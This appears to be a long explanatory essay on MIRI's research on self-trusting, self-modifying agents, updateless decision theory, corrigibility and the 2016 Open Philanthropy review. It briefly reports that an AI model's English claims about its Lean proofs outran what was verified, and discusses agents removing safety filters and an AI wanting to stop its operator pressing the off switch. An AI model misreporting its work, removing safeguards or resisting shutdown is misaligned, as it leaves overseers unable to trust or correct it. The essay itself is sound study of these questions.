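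This lets an estimator trust itself more than a proof checker can. If a checker accepted its own soundness schema, Löb's theorem would give it a proof that 3 and 5 pay $20, and nothing the checker learned later could cancel that proof. An estimator might instead presume that its own estimates are reliable, much as it presumes that two events are independent. Someone could perhaps turn that presumption into a Löb-style argument that 3 and 5 pay $20. But the calculation that 3 × 5 = 15 proves otherwise, so it would override the argument, and the mistake would not spread to every other statement.

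Statements that nobody has proved or refuted are harder, because there is no calculation to correct a bad argument. A Löb-style argument for φ would work equally well for "not φ", and the estimator would have to recognise that neither is a reason to change its guess. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can do this. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, and they knew of no estimator with all six. One of the six is that irrelevant arguments should not change its guesses. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes move a guess further from the truth. An estimator could therefore reasonably trust its later self to do better on the whole, but not on every question.

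## When will an agent that maximises expected utility leave itself unchanged?

A proof-based parent approves a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good. An agent that maximises expected utility can instead ask whether it expects to do better by changing the successor than by leaving it alone, which is an easier question. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues use this comparison to define trust. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available.

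In these terms, an agent's properties tile if the agent trusts its later self, even when it could remove those properties. Armstrong's argument that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning did not show that any such agent tiles. An earlier post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, listed conditions that an expected utility maximiser would have to meet to tile. A logical inductor meets some of them in the limit, but the post's author warned that the proof might have serious problems.

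A desirable property rarely tiles by itself. For example, an agent that maximises profit might have a filter that blocks illegal actions. The filter is not part of what the agent maximises, so if some of the blocked actions look profitable, the agent has a reason to remove the filter. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole ways of making decisions, and ask whether an agent that uses one would want to keep using it.

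### Self-modification as editing a table

The model represents an agent by its policy, a table that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. The agent's memories count as part of the observation. A self-modifying action overwrites other entries in the table. Each such action has a pretend version that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot holds a soldering iron to its own circuits without altering them.

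Suppose a robot's table has the entries "morning: rewire myself to recharge this evening" and "evening: keep working". The robot will rewire itself and then recharge. A table with the entries "morning: pretend to rewire myself" and "evening: recharge" produces the same outward behaviour without any rewiring. Removing every self-modification in this way gives the effective policy.

Demski and colleagues have to assume that each policy has exactly one effective policy. This excludes rewrites that overwrite one another forever and cases where the result depends on which rewrite we remove first. They also treat every rewrite as certain to work, though they say they are not convinced this is the best way to set up the problem.

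### Acting as one would have wanted to commit

The agents in these results follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on decision theory. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its present observation. Counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published the same year, shows the difference this makes.

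Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that pays just loses $10.

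An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two most popular decision theories, will keep its $10 at that point. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. If an agent that follows either theory knows about the game in advance, it will want to modify itself so that it pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile. A UDT agent pays without modifying itself.

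Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, fills in the table one entry at a time. When the agent observes o, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(u | π\*(o) = a).

Here u is the agent's utility, and π\* is the agent's name for its own policy, so "π\*(o) = a" means "when I observe o, I do a". E is the expected value under the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. The agent does not know its whole policy in advance, so it can consider what would follow from each action.

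This version has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose we ask an agent to press a red or a green button. We then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

Pressing green twice is best. But suppose the agent's prior gives only a 20 per cent chance that it will press green on the other turn, whichever button it presses on this one. Green is then worth 20 per cent of $10, or $2, and red is worth 80 per cent of $5, or $4. The agent presses red, and for the same reason it presses red on the other turn. If we did not tell it which turn it was on, it would use the same table entry for both turns and press green each time.

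In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole table at once by picking the policy π that maximises E(u | π\* = π). This game has four possible tables. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and the mixed tables earn nothing, so the agent presses green both times.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

The simplest tiling result concerns UDT 1.1. It assumes policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could have walked another way, but not for being written in C++ if a Python program that behaved the same way would go unpunished. Any tiling theorem needs some assumption of this sort, because otherwise the environment could reward agents simply for rewriting themselves.

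Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none and behaves the same way. By policy fairness, the two policies have equal expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem allows ties. An agent that expects the same utility with or without a safeguard has no reason to keep it or remove it.

Demski and colleagues found the result "not very satisfying" for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. If it repeats the calculation at each decision, it gets the same responses every time. A powerful agent could not work out all these responses in advance, and under the Vingean principle it should not have to.

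### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, because it considers one entry while remaining uncertain about the others. But it also has a reason to modify itself. In the button game, an agent that expects to press red on its other turn would earn $10 by pressing green now and reprogramming itself to press green next time, compared with $4 by pressing red. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

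One way is to assume policy coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the action the agent actually takes in that situation. The button game with a 20 per cent chance of green violates this assumption, because two green presses are better than two red ones, but a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

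If policy coordination and policy fairness both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy. Policy coordination then implies that each action in the effective policy looks at least as good on its own as the action it replaces. None of these replacements is a self-modification, so the agent always has an alternative that looks at least as good as modifying itself.

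This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. The agent trusts itself because we assumed that it never ends up with a worse policy than it could have had, and the proof barely uses how the agent makes decisions. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and set out to replace it.

### An agent that reasons about its later choice

Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five narrower assumptions. "Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value.

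| Assumption | What it requires | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite fixes one action in one other situation, and that action is not itself a rewrite | The agent can replace its whole program |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then taking the fixed action anyway | Someone pays agents to rewrite themselves |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least the value of the best pair of actions if its later action is whichever one belongs to that pair | The agent is unsure which action that will turn out to be |
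| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair | The agent expects to press red on its other turn |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, whatever action that leads to | The agent suspects a fault in its hardware |

In the button game, let the rewrite be "press green now, and reprogram myself to press green next time". The proof that the agent does not prefer it goes like this:

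1. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as pressing green now and then pressing green next time without being forced to.
2. This cannot be worth more than the best possible pair of actions.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least that much from making the best choice now and later taking whichever action belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, that later action is the one that will look best on its own.
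5. By knowledge of decision procedure, the later action will be the one that looks best on its own in any case, so the agent needs to fix nothing in advance.
6. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action now.

The agent in this proof reasons about how it will decide without needing to know what it will decide, as the Vingean principle requires. The proof-based parent in the two-register example got stuck because it needed to know that whatever its successor proved was true. Line 3 is the corresponding step here, and it is a direct assumption about the agent's beliefs, concerning expected values.

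Faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that its next calculation will come out green. Pressing green now is worth $8. Pressing green and reprogramming itself is worth $10, so the agent prefers to reprogram itself, even though it thinks its later self will probably do the right thing. To satisfy the assumption, it would have to expect the full $10 from pressing green without reprogramming itself. An agent could do the second calculation immediately in a game this simple, but not in a harder problem.

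Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think this almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent need not predict its later action, but it must estimate that action's value as well as if it had predicted the action.

The estimate may also be too high, because the assumption only sets a minimum for it. An agent that wrongly believed its later choices would be brilliant could satisfy the assumption and leave itself unchanged. An agent may therefore meet the theorem's conditions for trusting its later self even if its later self doesn't deserve that trust.

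Fine-grained fairness can fail even when nobody rewards or punishes rewriting. A UDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Someone who programs an AI today to keep a promise in a thousand years may be choosing much as other people would, while an AI left to decide then may be choosing more as other AIs would. The promise is kept either way, but the two decisions are evidence about different agents, so their expected utilities may differ.

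An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, assumes that knowing one of the agent's actions would never change the best choice for another. No agent satisfies this in the button game, because the best colour to press is the one pressed on the other turn. Action coordination is a weaker assumption, and an agent that is certain it will press green on both turns satisfies it.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that allowing changes to only one entry at a time is a severe restriction. They expect that later theorems can relax it considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent cannot learn whether a change that affects infinitely many later actions is good, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences.

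The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own expected values. The 2013 system for probabilities about probabilities could supply them, but no program can compute it.

### When the agent has not finished thinking

An agent has a natural reason to leave a choice to its later self, which will have had more time to think. This reason plays no part in the theorem, because all the theorem's expected values come from one fixed set of probabilities. Demski and colleagues would like a version in which the agent's beliefs improve with thought, as a logical inductor's do.

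UDT does not combine easily with such an agent. It tells the agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to at the beginning, but a logical inductor's initial probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent would be acting on its least informed beliefs. The agent needs to use the results of its later reasoning without giving up the advantages of commitment.

A variation on counterfactual mugging shows what this might look like. Omega uses a biased coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent sees some demonstration tosses.

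Suppose that, when the coin lands tails, Omega asks only what the agent would have done on heads after seeing these same demonstration tosses. UDT 1.1 then estimates the coin's bias from the demonstration and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11, the point at which the expected loss of $10 × 10/11 equals the expected gain of $100 × 1/11.

Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. Being willing to pay after a long run of heads now raises the agent's chance of receiving the $100 whenever the coin lands tails. UDT 1.1 therefore pays regardless of which demonstration it has seen.

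The agent uses the evidence only in the version where Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason to keep to an earlier commitment.

Even defining an observation is hard in this setting. An agent that thinks for another day changes its beliefs without seeing anything new, so its observation has to be its entire state of belief. But a logical inductor gives prices to only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any sentence priced that day.

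In unpublished work, Eisenstat added rules for these very long sentences, so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on learning what the new prices are. But an inductor can satisfy his rules by being certain that its prices will never change, in which case it gave probability zero to every change that occurs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more rules of this kind would allow a tiling theorem, but they do not have one.

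### Later attempts to relax the assumptions

Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025) allows the agent to assign any action some probability of disrupting its computation, instead of treating self-modifications as a separate class of actions with known effects. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine. A robot that climbs a ladder may fall and damage its processor, even though it was not trying to modify itself.

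*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) returns to the assumption that the agent knows the value of a choice it has not yet made, and first allows a fixed error in the agent's estimate of that value. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best pair's value by at most $2, no rewrite can look more than $2 better than the best ordinary action. The button-pressing agent that was 80 per cent sure of its next choice had a shortfall of exactly $2. The later steps of the proof do not increase the error.

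The agent then faces the same pair of decisions many times and learns the payoff of each combination of actions. Under further conditions on how it learns, its average shortfall and the average strength of its preference for rewriting itself both approach zero. This requires accurate beliefs only about payoffs and the statements the agent uses to compare actions.

An average can approach zero even if the mistakes never stop. For example, an agent that valued rewriting itself $2 more than staying unchanged on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would meet this standard. That may be good enough for a repeated game, where a bad round does little harm, but a real agent that carried out a harmful rewrite on round 10 might not be the same agent on round 11. Yudkowsky originally turned to proof to avoid a risk that recurred with every rewrite.

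The argument also needs branch independence, the condition that the agent's choice in one situation is not evidence about its choice in the other. In the paper's example of what can go wrong without it, action A pays 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other choice, and action B pays 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whatever the other choice is. But if taking A is evidence that the other choice will be the bad one, and taking B evidence that it will be the good one, then A pays 0.2 and B pays 0.8. Excluding such cases is a real limitation for UDT, which is supposed to take account of correlations between choices.

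*Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to do without the condition. The agent can consider only the cases where its action is best whatever its other choice is, and settle for the best outcome among them, though it may miss a better outcome elsewhere. Or it can commit to exploring by trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It then learns what each combination yields, and the argument holds without any assumption about how the payoffs are related.

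Fine-grained fairness lets an exploring agent learn the value of an irreversible rewrite by pretending to rewrite itself and then taking the action that the rewrite would have forced. But the agent still has to try every other action, including any that would cause a disaster. This approach does not help an agent that will make the decision only once.

All of this assumes that the rewrite leaves the agent with a single set of probabilities. A successor with its own logical inductor would have a second set, and the agent would need some way to compare the two. The paper leaves open how to do this, but suggests that the successor might need a description of which beliefs matter for its decisions and what standard they should meet.

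### Four relations of trust

Demski and colleagues name four uses for results about trust, depending on which agent trusts which.

**AI to AI.** This is the original problem of self-modification, extended to an AI that might remove its safeguards by manipulating people. Demski and colleagues think it is worth studying as a precaution, even for a system that supposedly cannot modify itself.

Tiling can also serve as a test of rationality. A decision theory that recommends switching to a different theory is in a sense inconsistent, and causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in the closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. Once the boxes are in place, causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change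 their contents. Before the prediction, it recommends becoming an agent that takes only the closed box. Such conclusions about rationality affect what we should expect when powerful AI agents try to coordinate.

**Human to AI.** Here a person asks whether people would have reason to wish that an AI built according to a certain proposal were different. This is a version of the alignment problem. An AI can preserve bad properties as well as good ones, and this use of tiling is meant to help people decide which ones they want.

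**AI to human.** An AI is corrigible if it does not interfere when people try to correct it or shut it down. In terms of trust, it should let people make their own decisions and not want to prevent, encourage or otherwise manipulate those decisions. An AI that would prefer its operator not to press the off switch, and would change the operator's mind if it could, does not trust the operator in this sense.

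The 2025 theorems cover only an agent and its own later choices, which share one prior, one utility function and one decision rule. A person and an AI don't automatically share any of these. A person also can't assume they know an AI's decision procedure as easily as an agent can assume it knows its own. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they give significant practical advice on any of the four uses.

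### Human progress and AI progress as two inductors

Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. In a description of his research for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he says he wants to model something closer to what happens in the leading AI laboratories. One logical inductor represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, and a second represents the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other.

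An inductor's trust in its later self does not settle whether it can trust a second inductor, because the later self continues the same market, while a second inductor has its own traders and prices. Modelling people as inductors does have an advantage over giving them fixed utility functions, because it allows them to be unsure of their views and to improve them with thought. The model is therefore also relevant to how we give an AI feedback about moral questions we have not settled ourselves.

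*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) is Demski's report on the project, which he is pursuing with Anson Berns. They start from a philosophy paper, *Deference Done Better*, about when you should prefer to act on someone else's probabilities rather than your own. Roughly, you should when, for any gamble, learning that the other person expects at least a certain amount from it would lead you to expect at least that amount too. Demski translated the paper's results to logical inductors, which gave them a criterion for trustworthiness. They then tested proposals against it, with Berns looking mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones.

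Most of the mathematics came from Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, which Demski asked to check everything in Lean. This resembles the earlier division between an untrusted suggester and a trusted checker, and has a similar weakness. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is a good model of people and AI, or whether a convenient assumption was added to make it provable. Demski had not been reading the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems. Several times, he had questioned the AI about them and found large gaps between its claims in English and what had been verified in Lean, and he expected there were more. At the time of the report, he was working through the results by hand and thought a rough draft would take at least a couple more weeks.

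Demski also lists what the model leaves out. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignore the reasons for being updateless, so the project has for now set aside updatelessness, on which the 2025 theorems depended. The model does not cover self-fulfilling prophecies, where an AI's prediction comes true because people act on it. It also addresses only outer alignment, the choice of what an AI should aim at, and does not show that training would produce an AI with that aim.

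## Why was the research judged unusual, and does it apply to AI that does not reason by proof?

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It instead granted $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research.

MIRI had submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up but presented in person. Only Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL concerned reflection. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to learn what an extra researcher would add and partly because Christiano, who may have contributed to older work, was one of its advisers.

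The other three technical advisers were the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its program officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer.

### How good was the work?

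Open Philanthropy found the research hard to judge because MIRI worked outside mainstream academia and often studied problems that belonged to no academic field. Few people had the right background to evaluate the work, and Open Philanthropy could find only one outside reviewer for the HOL paper.

MIRI chose its problems this way on purpose. Soares said that some deep problems might not be especially hard, only badly suited to the usual methods, and that MIRI's most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He gave the example of using Löb's theorem in game theory, as Critch did to show how two programs could cooperate. One outside reviewer, who had looked briefly at several MIRI papers, wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

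Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

The HOL paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. Before the reviews, Soares gave a 10 per cent chance that outside reviewers would rate the paper as good, and predicted that a few would call its aim impossible "because something something Gödel".

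The comparison with a graduate student probably underrated MIRI's work. Two of the papers presented separate methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. MIRI's researchers cared about the methods because they were hard to combine, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. That result had no outside review in 2016.

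It got one the following year, from a machine-learning researcher who, according to Open Philanthropy, was generally regarded as outstanding. The review was very positive, and Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. An outside critic lost a $1,000 even-odds bet that the next assessment would be no better than the first, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI. The review mainly changed Open Philanthropy's view of what MIRI's researchers could do. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that the research would be useful, because of the opinions of most of its advisers.

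Yudkowsky thought impressive mathematics was the wrong thing to look for. In an email that Soares published with his comments, he wrote that a difficult proof from MIRI was a sign of "flailing around" in a subject it did not yet understand. He expected the ideas eventually used in a safe AI to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, that a reviewer would think anyone could have come up with.

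Yudkowsky's example was an AI with an off switch. People used to joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong then proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed it. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because anyone who knew about it would see that there was a problem to solve. By this standard, MIRI had already made progress by stating the Löbian obstacle clearly. But the standard makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether MIRI is making progress, since a hard result and an easy one can both count in its favour. It also assumes that a real AI would have the problem.

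### The objection from rules of thumb

Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisers that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on examples, and nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network reasons.

One adviser who reviewed the HOL paper expected practical AI agents to be "heuristic reasoners", relying mainly on rules of thumb and using logic where it was useful. Another adviser thought that a reasoner using probabilities could judge its own reliability from the kind of evidence people use, and so would probably not meet the Löbian obstacle. This adviser also expected we would have to train AI systems to reason well and learn from experience how reliable they were.

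In the two-register example, the proof-based parent refused to build a successor that stood to earn $20 or lose $1,000. Now suppose that the parent goes by averages, and that the successor has been right in 999 out of 1,000 similar problems. If that record is a good guide, building the successor is worth

0.999 × $20 − 0.001 × $1,000 = $18.98

on average, and leaving the registers blank is worth nothing. The parent should build any successor that it expects to be right more than about 98 per cent of the time. It never has to establish that all the successor's conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem does not get in the way.

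This parent gives up the protection that led Yudkowsky to choose proof, because every rewrite carries a new risk. A good record on past problems is also weak evidence of how a successor will handle very different ones. The objection therefore shows that an agent can approve successors without a general proof of soundness, but not that it can do so safely many times.

According to Open Philanthropy's published reviews, the adviser who expected to rely on experience thought that anyone who found the case "open-and-shut" had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for MIRI's work. This adviser thought developers might one day prove strong claims about an AI that still had a wide range of actions open to it, which would probably make work like the HOL paper very relevant. The adviser found this less plausible than the assumptions behind some other safety research, but thought the case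 for the work's relevance was significantly stronger if it did happen. The adviser who expected heuristic reasoners rated the paper less promising than usual.

### Do heuristics inherit the problem?

Soares conceded that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and that a principled way of reasoning with probabilities would probably not run into the same trouble. People, after all, more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he did not think relying on heuristics made the research unnecessary, because a heuristic approximation of a method that doesn't work probably won't work very well either.

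MIRI's own results count against this as a general rule, because they include two cases where a close approximation works although the exact ideal fails. A system cannot know all its own probabilities exactly, but it can know them to within any margin of error, however small. Logical inductors come to trust their later selves if the threshold of confidence is slightly blurred.

The argument is stronger for the procrastination paradox, since an agent may put off pressing the button forever whether it trusts its later self because of a proof or a rule of thumb. People who postpone a task every day because they are sure they will do it tomorrow make the same mistake. After a week they can notice that the task is still not done, and an AI that learns from experience might notice too. But some failures happen only once, and a designer would want to know about those in advance. Soares's more modest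 conclusion, that anyone designing heuristics for self-reference should know which kinds are reliable, still holds even though his general rule does not.

He also pointed out that diagonalization "isn't specific to logic-based systems". A diagonal argument constructs a case that depends on a system's own answer and makes that answer wrong. Suppose a neural network that does not use proofs predicts whether a trader will buy a share, and the trader reads the prediction and does the opposite. The prediction will be wrong however much data the network was trained on.

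He was right about this, but the error does much more harm in a proof system, where a theory that proved its own soundness schema would prove every statement. The network is wrong about one trader who deliberately contradicts it, and may still predict everyone else well. The probabilistic systems MIRI studied had the most difficulty with sentences about their own probabilities, and had no trouble concluding that 3 × 5 is 15. An ordinary decision about a successor need not involve a sentence that contradicts the agent's own answer.

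Soares also replied that MIRI used logic because it was the tool available. An AI has to reason about what programs will do, including its own program and its successors', often without time to run them. Logic is the main mathematical tool for stating and manipulating claims such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI would gladly use better tools when they appeared, and its work on logical uncertainty was an attempt to develop some. Soares compared MIRI's method to "tugging on loose threads" to see where they led.

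Reflective oracles and logical induction are the best evidence for this method. Neither describes an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a fixed theory, so both go beyond the problem MIRI started from. But they still describe ideal reasoners, and some reviewers thought studying ideal reasoners was the wrong approach. An adviser who reviewed an earlier paper on logical uncertainty wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably, not how it would behave given unlimited time.

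For comparison, this adviser described a flaw in Q-learning, a common way of training agents by reward, which systematically makes agents too optimistic about the situations they might get into. Researchers developed a correction called double Q-learning, which improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that this was good research, but expected the machine-learning community to do such work without MIRI's help.

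He traced the remaining disagreement to two questions. He thought that making a very capable AI safe without understanding how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers expected. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. In a fundraising post that autumn, he wrote that most of MIRI's work aimed to supply ideas that would lead developers towards designs that were easier to understand than existing ones. On this view, it mattered less that the work did not apply to existing AI systems, because MIRI wanted to help replace those systems.

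### Why mathematical logic?

People argued online about MIRI's choice of field soon after the tiling paper appeared. One critic asked why to expect mathematical logic to be the key to AI safety, rather than game theory, physics or the study of neural networks. Supporters answered that an AI has to reason, that logic is the formal study of reasoning, and that nobody can trust a reasoner built on principles they don't understand.

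The critic replied that people reason without mathematical logic and can make useful things without understanding them. For example, someone can build a working window shade without knowing how it blocks light. The critic's other example was the Chinese economy, which keeps improving itself and, in the critic's view, has kept to the goal of raising national income.

However, anyone can see whether a shade is keeping the light out, and officials can change a policy that isn't working. People might not have the same chance to correct an AI that rewrites itself. This is a reason to understand it first, but it does not favour logic over other methods. One supporter said that the theorems of logic will hold whatever concepts an AI ends up using. The critic replied that, by the same reasoning, one should use logic to build a successful marriage or fly an aeroplane. This seems a fair reply, since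 a theorem can apply to a system without revealing anything useful about it.

Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, made a more technical objection. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has some interesting property, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do, because they write those programs to be easy to analyse. Steinhardt argued that an AI could design a successor the same way and require a proof of safety with every change.

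A participant in MIRI's April 2013 workshop replied that MIRI had started by requiring such proofs. The difficulty arises when the successor will itself approve further successors by proof. Nobody can examine the millionth machine in the line, because the machine before it will have designed it on principles we don't know. The first machine therefore has to trust proofs it has not seen.

This answers Steinhardt's proposal but not his wider doubt about whether an AI would need that much certainty. To find out where they disagreed, the workshop participant suggested imagining a working copy of Steinhardt's brain on a computer, which tries to make itself far more intelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. The participant expected the copy to end up with different values, stop functioning, or give up because it could not be confident enough in each change. Only formal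 proof seemed able to provide that confidence.

Steinhardt accepted, with some hedging, this summary of his view: ordinary human reasoning could not do this safely, but its existence suggested that some other kind of reasoning could, without being subject to Löb's theorem. Logical induction later supported part of this idea, but its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they would not help the copy of Steinhardt decide whether to make its next change.

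Christiano took a position between the two. He thought others had overstated the importance of his result on probabilities, and he did not insist that an AI should prove things about itself. But nobody had a formal account of how a reasoner could conclude that its decisions were good because its beliefs were accurate. People evidently reason this way, and he thought it was worth finding out how.

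The workshop participant had defended the research partly by predicting that a real self-improving AI would rely on something very like formal proof for most of its changes, which would make the Löbian obstacle a practical problem. Three years later, Soares did not expect AI to work this way, and valued the obstacle for what it might reveal about reasoning in general. Soares's defence is easier to accept, but it gives a developer less reason to think that solving the problem will make a particular AI safer.

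### Dewey's estimate

Dewey's own assessment, published in 2017, covered everything MIRI called highly reliable agent design, so his figures are not about the Löbian obstacle alone.

He agreed with MIRI that existing models of ideal agents, such as AIXI, were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of its workings that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's approach would provide such a description. He could not find any case where a complete set of axioms for how an AI should reason had helped someone repair or design a real system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was much weaker help than MIRI hoped for.

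He also thought that a theory could be correct and still use the wrong concepts. For example, a neural network that learns to predict its inputs might approximate Solomonoff's ideal method, but describing it that way might reveal nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build safe advanced AI if they did little other work on the problem. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected other work to make the theory less necessary. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision could then result only from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He acknowledged that this might be much harder with an AI far more capable than a person.

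Soares replied that basic theory had helped engineers before, citing Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. He also warned that small early mistakes can have serious consequences. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security flaws.

Dewey doubted that MIRI's theory would be useful in the way Shannon's and Bayes's are, though he did not deny that theory can be useful. Engineers can calculate with Bayes's rule, or approximate it when the full calculation is too long, but the published algorithm for logical induction is too slow to run. A practical method derived from that algorithm would have been strong evidence against Dewey's estimate.

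Dewey also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers had become enthusiastic about the work, and that even some who took the risks seriously had not. This is weaker evidence, as he partly recognised. He thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy although few professional philosophers had taken it up, but in that case he knew of some who had examined it carefully and thought well of it. He still wanted somebody to fund MIRI's research, because few others would do it and he thought even a 10 per cent chance of significant help was worth some money.

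### Deep learning and MIRI's change of course

MIRI had begun to diversify its research before the 2016 review was finished. That year it published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, with eight lines of research on systems more like the ones other researchers were building. MIRI asked, for example, how to train an AI to take actions that its overseers could meaningfully assess, and how to discourage it from causing side effects.

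In 2017 MIRI started another programme, which involved much more engineering, and continued its older research alongside it. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), one of the new programme's aims was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI kept most of its new research private by default, so outsiders could not judge it as they had judged the earlier papers. In December 2020, Soares announced that the effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

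The Löbian obstacle belonged to the older programme, so this announcement was not an assessment of it. MIRI does not seem to have been short of money, since Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7.7 million for it in 2020. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI continued to support its agent-foundations team but did not try to enlarge it.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI (2024) gives two main reasons for the change. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had turned out to be more willing than expected to listen to warnings about extinction. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the halt would have to last long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward".

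OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contributed to the loss of hope. They impressed some of MIRI's staff more than expected and made it seem more plausible that people could build a catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years, or around 2032. That is within the 20 years that Open Philanthropy's advisers considered in 2016, and the models that had impressed MIRI were built with deep learning. MIRI's researchers had therefore come to expect roughly the situation in which the advisers had thought its earlier work was least likely to help.

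The success of deep learning also counts against Soares's hope that basic research would lead developers to a more understandable kind of AI, but not against his belief that an AI nobody understands will be hard to make safe. He and the advisers had agreed that, by default, people would not understand the first very capable systems in any principled way. They disagreed about how dangerous that would be, and MIRI's later statements are more pessimistic on this point than its earlier ones. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that people should find ways to make humans more intelligent before trying to align such systems.

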